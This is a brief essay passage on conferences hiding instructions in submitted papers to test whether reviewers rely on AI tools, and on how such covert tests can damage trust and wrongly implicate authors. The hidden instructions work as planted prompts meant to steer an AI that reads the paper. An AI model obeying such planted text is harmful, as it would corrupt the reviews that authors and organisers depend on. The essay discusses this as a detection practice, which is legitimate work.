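Tests like these can also damage trust, as Sören Auer objected when NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The objection is strongest when the test is secret and people are punished based on the results. Organisations can partly address it by telling people beforehand that they will be tested. ICML's reviewers knew this for most of the review period. A warning need not spoil the test, since airport screeners, for example, can know that false images will appear without knowing when. It may even make them look harder.

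A warning doesn't protect people outside the test. Auer rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the instruction, and an officer who finds a planted error might similarly blame a colleague or a witness. An organisation that plants errors therefore has to tell the reviewer which ones it planted before anyone acts on them.
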